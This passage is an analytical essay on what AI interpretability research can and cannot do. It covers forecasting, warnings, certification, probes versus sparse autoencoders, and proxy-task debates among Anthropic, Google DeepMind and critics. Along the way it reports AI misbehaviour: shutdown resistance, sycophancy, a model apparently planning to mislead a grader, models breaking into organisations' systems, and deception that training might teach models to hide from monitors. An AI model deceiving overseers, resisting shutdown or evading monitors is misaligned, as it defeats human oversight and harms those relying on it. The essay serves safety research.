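A simple model shows how a network's internals could give advance warning of such a jump. An induction head depends on a head in an earlier layer that records, for each word, the word before it. Suppose the ability is *a* × *b*, where *a* and *b* are the strengths of the two heads on a scale from 0 to 1. Since each head is useless without the other, training strengthens each in proportion to the other's strength. If both start at 0.01, they grow exponentially. Halfway through the time they take to reach full strength,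 each head has reached 0.1, but the ability is only 1 per cent of its final level. A test with 100 questions could easily miss it, while measuring the heads would show that each had grown tenfold.

Forecasters need to know which heads to measure to get this warning, and researchers learned that only by studying a jump that had already happened. The longlist contains no example of a jump predicted beforehand from a model's internals. OpenAI's researchers came closer to a forecast when they used a sparse circuit to predict a mistake that dense models also made. But forecasting for safety would require predicting what a more capable model will do, and that model may have mechanisms that earlier ones lacked.

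Regularities found in one kind of network can also fail in another. In image classifiers, researchers had found neurons with clear meanings, such as car detectors. Amodei recounts that when Anthropic began studying language models in 2021, its researchers found some neurons like these but couldn't make sense of the vast majority. A forecast that people could understand language models neuron by neuron would therefore have been wrong. Even nearly identical networks can differ, as the hundred networks trained to combine rearrangements of objects did.

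### Warning people of a danger

Several policy uses, such as coordinating a slowdown, depend on convincing people that a danger is real. One convincing case would be enough, so researchers could leave nearly all of the network unexplained.

Amodei thinks that a "smoking gun" of this kind would most likely come from interpretability. He wrote in 2025 that models could deceive people after somewhat artificial training, but that nobody had evidence of a general intention to deceive for the sake of power. He doubted that companies would slow down even within democratic countries, because AI is worth so much money, but thought that truly compelling evidence might make a slowdown "just barely possible".

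Redwood Research takes nearly the opposite view, that evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioural to be legible. I think this is right for most audiences, since few people can judge whether a feature represents what a company claims. Nobody needed interpretability to see that Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations' systems. Internal evidence could still help researchers find an input on which anyone can see the model misbehave, or establish why a model did something people already know about.

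False warnings also do harm. Nanda told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in July 2025 that he had wanted to study Palisade's reports of shutdown resistance because he thought the danger might be real. His manager expected the project to be boring, and Nanda concluded that the manager was right. He wants his team to tell decision makers when a demonstration isn't frightening, so that they will believe the team when it does warn them. Before issuing a warning, researchers therefore need to understand enough of the model to rule out innocent explanations of the demonstrated behavior, but they don't need to understand the rest of the model.

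### Certifying someone else's model

Rival developers who want to trust each other's models need proof of absence, and so does a regulator who wants to certify that a model is safe. They are in a worse position than developers checking their own model, because the company that owns the model may have something to hide and controls what they can inspect. Even a perfect inspection would not help if the company then ran a different model.

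Nanda's interview gives an example of how a certificate could be wrong. Researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When asked how to get to the tower, the model gave directions to Rome by train, so the edit seemed to have replaced the old fact. But the edited model also answered Rome when someone mentioned the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, so the researchers may only have added a new record that outweighed the old one.

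Nanda thinks methods for making models forget dangerous knowledge have the same weakness, because they suppress the knowledge instead of removing it. Suppose a company wants to publish a model's weights and shows a regulator that the model no longer answers questions about biological weapons. The regulator might certify the model as safe, but anyone who downloaded the weights could probably undo the suppression.

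Governments can also ask for weaker claims. A law that makes a bank explain why it refused a mortgage requires an account of one decision, and a disclosure rule requires no particular level of understanding. In 2025, Amodei recommended disclosure but opposed making companies scan their models at that stage, because it wasn't clear what a law should ask them to do. Without a standard for the scan, a company could comply by running a search that would miss almost everything.

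Norms can require just as little understanding of a network. Amodei suggests that companies treat interpretability as a hidden test for their most important models, be very hesitant to train such a model on the results, and avoid consulting the results too often during one training run. An outsider could check whether a company had followed this norm by reading its training records, without understanding any of the network.

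Amodei also sees a role for interpretability if people ever decide that AI systems might deserve moral consideration. They couldn't trust what a model said about its wellbeing, because developers might accidentally have trained it to pretend to be fine. People might need only a broad understanding of the network to find evidence that its computation resembles that of animal brains. Measuring its wellbeing would be more like monitoring, but people would have no examples they could label with confidence.

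Changing the culture of machine learning requires the least understanding of a network. Olah compares the field to people who have only seen bridges built by piling up wood, and so don't know what to worry about in a bigger bridge. Once they have seen someone analyse a bridge's structure, they notice when nobody has done so. Explaining a few networks well, even small and harmless ones, could similarly lead researchers to notice when nobody has analysed a network.

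Olah also helped change what researchers get credit for. Academic careers depended on papers that set records on benchmarks, so he founded *Distill*, a journal that also published explanations and visualisations of networks. He accepts that understanding models better could help engineers build more powerful ones, but expects the benefits to outweigh this risk. By the time of Nanda's interview, the field had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years, and Nanda thought it was probably too popular compared with other alignment research.

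### Amodei's goal for 2027

Amodei's goal is for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027, which is narrower than some press coverage suggested. Gülen (2025) describes the goal correctly, but the headline, *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027*, greatly overstates it. Amodei allowed five to ten years, until 2030 to 2035, for a true "MRI for AI" that could diagnose problems in even very advanced models.

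He didn't define which problems count or how often a tool must find them to be reliable, so people may disagree about whether Anthropic has met the goal. Sheshadri and colleagues' benchmark suggests that the goal is still some way off, since the average success rate was barely half even for the easiest kind of model. A stronger auditing agent might do better.

Nanda told Wiblin that he hoped for "mediumly" reliable detection of deceptive AI, combined with other safeguards. Wiblin's introduction to the interview suggests this might mean that researchers could pick up 90 per cent of the concepts a model is using, 90 per cent of the time. They would then have an 81 per cent chance of detecting a randomly chosen concept on any one occasion. That might be enough to detect most problems, unless the concepts involved in serious problems tend to be among the 10 per cent that the tools can't pick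 up.

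## Whether partial understanding adds anything to simpler methods

An interpretability tool can work and still not be worth using. In Sheshadri and colleagues' benchmark, activation oracles usually uncovered one model's scepticism about AI regulation, but two tools that used only the model's text did so slightly more often. Each use of interpretability therefore has two thresholds of explanatory coverage. At the lower one it works. At the other, which is usually higher, it does better than questioning the model, reading its written reasoning, training a probe or improving the data. (Probes count as a simple method here, although they read a model's internals.)

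The higher threshold depends on which alternatives are available. Reading a model's reasoning became a serious alternative to interpretability only when models began to reason at length in ordinary language, and it would stop being one if they started to reason in a form that people can't read.

An interpretability tool can also add something without beating the simpler method. Suppose reading a model's reasoning detects 80 per cent of hidden flaws and the tool detects 60 per cent. Together they detect 92 per cent if they fail independently, but still only 80 per cent if reading the reasoning already catches every flaw the tool finds. An experiment that reports only which method scored higher can't distinguish these cases.

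### Why modest success might be useless

Simple methods are enough for modest goals, such as noticing that a model flatters its users, but ruling out scheming requires an almost complete explanation of the network. If so, a partial explanation is unnecessary for the modest goals and insufficient for ruling out scheming. Ryan Greenblatt came to roughly this conclusion in a comment on *Against almost every theory of impact of interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's August 2023 critique. He wrote that mechanistic interpretability "probably has to succeed very ambitiously to be useful".

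Greenblatt meant only work that starts from neurons and circuits and builds upwards. He thought methods that start from broad properties of a model had a clearer path to being useful.

Greenblatt used "ambitious success" to mean that researchers could pick almost any part of a model at random and explain 90 per cent of the optimisation that training had applied to it. If every part were explained that well, the explanations would perform as well as the same model trained with 90 per cent of the compute, which is about 99.9 per cent of the loss recovered on the illustrative curve. Researchers would also have to combine the explanations and use the result to answer questions. Greenblatt thought the field was very far from this, and guessed that even the explanation of curve detectors captures well under 10 per cent of the optimisation.

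Greenblatt's argument leaves out goals that are too hard for simple methods but still need little coverage of the network. For example, NLAs provided evidence that Claude Mythos Preview was thinking about how to mislead a grader. But NLAs don't trace circuits, and neither do probes or steering vectors. The internal methods with the best practical record are therefore mostly ones he exempted, so his claim has held up fairly well for the kind of work he had in mind.

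### Segerie's critique and the replies

Segerie extended the complaint to all interpretability, writing that whatever people wanted to do with it, they could probably do better without it. If Google DeepMind announced that it had discovered deception in a language model, he would expect the company to have found it through ordinary prompting.

He recommended reading models' written reasoning instead. He doubted that a model could plan a takeover in a single run of its network, so he thought it would have to write out its plan in steps people could read. He gave a hypothesis of this kind about a 60 per cent chance of being true, while Fabien Roger, who proposed it, gave it 20 per cent.

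Some later cases fit Segerie's expectations. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, gives the example of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that became extremely sycophantic. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody examined circuits or activations to find or fix it. Google DeepMind's study of shutdown resistance also succeeded without examining the model's internals.

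Segerie predicted less accurately what people could learn from a network. He thought looking inside was nearly useless for learning anything new, and cited a study of AlphaZero that had searched only for chess concepts people already knew. Schut and colleagues have since used AlphaZero's activations to teach grandmasters concepts that human players seemed to lack.

He also worried that partial explanations might give people a false sense of control, and that the field was attracting too many newcomers. At one training course in June 2023, 14 of the 16 research projects were about interpretability. An organiser of the course replied that the projects were mainly meant to teach engineering. The organiser's own alternative to interpretability had been a career in finance, not other safety research.

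Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, agreed that too many junior researchers were choosing interpretability, but he strongly disagreed with Segerie's reasoning. He argued that nobody could have described the uses of electricity before anyone knew what it was, and that interpretability is the best bet for a principled understanding of deep learning. Segerie replied that this argument would justify almost any research, and that people can only judge a research direction by examining its particular difficulties. Another commenter compared neural networks to superconductors. A theory of why a material superconducts might not help anyone manufacture it, and people can improve production without one. Ngo's argument is a good reason for some people to study networks out of curiosity, but it doesn't help a developer choose between interpretability and prompting for a particular audit.

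Rohin Shah, who worked at Google DeepMind but spoke for himself, saw interpretability as a bet on creating new abilities that other safety methods could use. In debate, for example, AI systems argue against each other before a judge. With good enough tools, the debaters could criticise each other's internal reasoning as well as their arguments. Shah admitted it was unclear how much this would add to ordinary cross-examination. He did not expect interpretability to beat the alternatives yet, but he wanted researchers to try practical tasks, mainly because people who misunderstand a model will fail at them.

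Segerie quoted Evan Hubinger on how hard it is to detect deception with interpretability, but Hubinger objected that detecting it with the other methods is even harder. A model doesn't have to write its deceptive reasoning in a form people can read, and training it not to write such reasoning might only teach it to hide its deception better.

### Sparse autoencoders against ordinary probes

Google DeepMind's researchers had expected sparse autoencoders to produce better probes. An ordinary linear probe can use any pattern in the activations, including coincidences in the training data. A probe limited to a few interpretable features should be less able to use such coincidences, and so should work better on new kinds of text. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested this in 2025 by training probes on the activations of Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models, to detect harmful requests.

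The researchers took harmful requests from HarmBench, which contains prompts for testing safeguards, and harmless ones from Alpaca, which contains everyday instructions. To make the task harder, they added jailbreaks to some requests and made others innocuous, for example by asking only for the request's word count. They trained the probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with different jailbreaks and different innocuous versions.

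| Probe | Familiar kinds of prompt | New kinds of prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary linear probe | AUROC of 1.0 | AUROC of 0.999 |
| One autoencoder feature | Could not fit even the training data | Worse than the linear probe |
| About 20 features | Nearly perfect | Distinctly worse than the linear probe |
| Linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction | 0.002 lower than on the real activations | 0.048 lower |

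On familiar prompts, a probe worked almost as well on the autoencoders' reconstruction as on the real activations. On new kinds of prompt, the probe on the real activations misranked about 1 in 1,000 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, while the probe on the reconstruction misranked about 1 in 20. Training the autoencoders further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap between feature-based and ordinary probes. The researchers couldn't tell whether the autoencoders had failed to learn the right features or whether harmful intent isn't a simple combination of features.

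*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports a broader test on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines. For each task, the researchers chose whichever of five ordinary kinds of probe did best on validation data, then repeated the selection with autoencoder probes as additional options. With plenty of training data, an autoencoder probe was chosen for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance on the test data fell slightly. An extra option can make results worse if it sometimes scores best on the validation data by luck.

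Autoencoder probes gave no improvement on average when training examples were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled, and often did worse than ordinary probes when the test examples differed from the training ones. In one task, probes had to detect the phrase "living room". The autoencoder probe used a feature for mentions of living rooms, but also an unrelated one for objects in scientific experiments. The researchers had a language model rank the probe's eight features by relevance, and keeping only the top-ranked one raised the AUROC on the altered test examples by 0.024. The same method raised it by 0.052 on another task, while a third task seemed to need all eight features.

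Autoencoders were more useful for finding faults in data. Smith and colleagues noticed that a feature for question marks separated their harmful prompts from their harmless ones, because only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected this before the final comparison, which probably helped the ordinary probes too, so the results understate what the autoencoder contributed. But Kantamneni and colleagues found similar faults by reading the texts that most strongly activated an ordinary probe. They write in *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* that autoencoders repeatedly showed a promising advantage, which disappeared when the team tried hard to find a strong baseline.

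Most later evidence points the same way. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests four kinds of autoencoder on artificial data with known features. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of those features while accounting for about 71 per cent of the variation. Orgad and colleagues cite a benchmark, AxBench, in which prompting and fine-tuning often controlled models better than interpretability methods did. Google DeepMind mentions one counterexample, in which autoencoders detected personal information better than simpler methods did, though they did worse on English text alone.

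Autoencoders did lead researchers to things they hadn't been looking for. While studying hallucinations, researchers on a project that Google DeepMind supervised found features that seemed to be active only for people or things the model knew facts about. Steering with these features could make the model invent facts about unknown names or claim not to know the answers to easy questions. The team concludes that autoencoders are powerful for this kind of discovery, but that researchers who already know what they are looking for do better to build a dataset for it.

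In the hidden-objective auditing game, a simple search of the training data by meaning worked well, and in another task, deleting gendered words did well at removing gender bias from a classifier. A researcher who had worked on the auditing game concluded that strong baselines like these make the earlier successes of autoencoders weaker evidence for the method. They also suggest, in the researcher's view, that tasks where any interpretability method beats simpler ones are rarer than people thought.

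### Test tasks or full understanding

By December 2025, Google DeepMind wanted researchers to judge all interpretability work, including ambitious reverse engineering, by its results on proxy tasks, which stand in for problems that researchers expect with future models. For example, auditing games stand in for the search for hidden goals. Google DeepMind also wanted researchers to try prompting, steering, probes and reading the model's written reasoning first, and to develop something more complicated only if these failed.

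The team based this partly on its own experience. It spent much of 2024 reducing autoencoders' reconstruction error, but nobody knew how low the error had to be for any particular purpose. The team says it learned little in the first six months about whether autoencoders could make activations interpretable in general. Good results on a task can also be misleading. A lie detector that reacts only when a model thinks something like "I should lie now" could score very well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception.

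A few days later, Leo Gao defended full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares testing a model's behaviour to debugging a program by making it print messages. Each message gives the programmer a little information, but the overall picture may still be wrong. A debugger, which shows the program's internal state, can reveal many false assumptions at once. Gao expects mechanistic understanding to help most when two explanations predict the same behaviour, for example that a model is scheming or that it isn't.

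His other argument is that future systems will probably be very different from current ones, and developers who know why a safety method works can better judge whether it will keep working, or at least notice when it is about to fail. Without that knowledge, they are like someone who changes a program's settings until it runs again but cannot predict what will break it next.

Gao also thinks the ambitious approach is making progress. In 2022, researchers explained a simple behaviour of GPT-2 Small with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. OpenAI's weight-sparse models perform tasks of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison favours the newer work because its models were specially trained, while GPT-2 Small is an ordinary model, but Gao guesses that the methods will extend to existing models.

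### Signals that wear out

A commenter on Gao's post argues that the risk of teaching models to hide bad behaviour limits how well any method that selects or trains models against a signal of that behaviour can work. Full understanding might be less limited, since developers could find and correct the cause of the signal. It might also be harder for a model to evade.

The ceiling matters most for training, because training can exploit whatever remains unexplained. For that use, the argument supports ambitious interpretability only if the research succeeds about as fully as Greenblatt required. The ceiling matters much less for explaining a past incident, because the model has already acted and can't adapt to the investigation.

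A critic of Google DeepMind's approach objected in 2026 that test tasks reward beating baselines rather than understanding models. The critic argued that researchers who use model internals take on extra work and complexity, then compete with people who don't. The projects that continue are the ones that improved a score, whether or not anyone learned how the model works. The critic's example was NLAs, which can't show which part of an activation led to a description. The critic thought researchers should commit either to understanding the model or to improving the score.

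The objection applies well to comparisons that measure only the accuracy of probes, but it is weaker against tasks that test an explanation. For example, "Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" claims that one direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses requests. If so, removing that direction should make the model comply with harmful requests. The test would have counted against the explanation if the model had kept refusing.

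Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows how choosing a metric too early can mislead researchers. According to Google DeepMind, several steering vectors completely stopped the model from mentioning tests but did not make it misbehave. A team that only wanted to reduce mentions of tests might have stopped there. Aiming for a higher rate of misbehaviour would have been worse, because the researchers needed to measure that rate without bias. Jack Lindsey, who led the work, finds objective tasks useful for checking a final result but not particularly helpful during the research.

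### Feasibility, time and future systems

The two sides disagree less about what the field should do than their language suggests. Google DeepMind wants ambitious reverse engineering to continue as one bet among several. A commenter who told Gao that full understanding is unattainable still liked most of the ambitious projects, and thought the two of them might hardly disagree about what to do. The two sides disagree mainly about what the next researcher to enter the field should work on.

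People disagree partly about whether near-complete understanding is possible. Google DeepMind sees no sign that autoencoders' errors will disappear or that interpretable models will become cheap enough to replace the most capable ones. It thinks networks have some clear structure and a long tail of messy rules, and that interpretability's successes have come from the clear structure. Gao accepts that full understanding may be impossible but thinks the possible benefit justifies the attempt. The commenter who described the ceiling would call a project promising if it might lead somewhere after ten years of work, perhaps with much help from AI systems. People could therefore agree about today's results and still disagree about whether a project is promising.

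The value of an ambitious project then depends heavily on how much time remains. Suppose one needs eight years and has a 10 per cent chance of success if it gets them. If there is a 50 per cent chance that dangerous systems arrive sooner, its chance of helping in time is only 5 per cent. Google DeepMind wants its work to pay off within about ten years, and gives particular weight to the possibility that AGI arrives in two to five years. It would still want regular tests if AGI were 20 years away, because it expects research with frequent feedback to progress faster.

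The two sides also disagree about how much future systems will resemble current ones. Google DeepMind expects that, if timelines are short, the first truly dangerous systems will be fairly similar to current language models, so methods that work now may still work then. It also doubts that anyone can tell which basic findings will carry over, since much of what interpretability researchers study already fails to carry over. Gao expects future systems to differ more from current ones, which would make general principles more valuable than methods that fit current models.

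Some changes could make simpler methods fail before interpretability does. If models began to reason in vectors instead of words, people could no longer read their reasoning, and interpretability would need to cover less of the network to be the best method available. Google DeepMind considers detecting deception in such models extremely important, but knows too little about what they will be like to study the problem productively now. Potts expects behavioural tests to start failing as the stakes rise and situations become more adversarial. If his livelihood depended on assessing a model's risks, he would rely on a massive amount of adversarial testing in the near term and invest seriously in interpretability for the long term.
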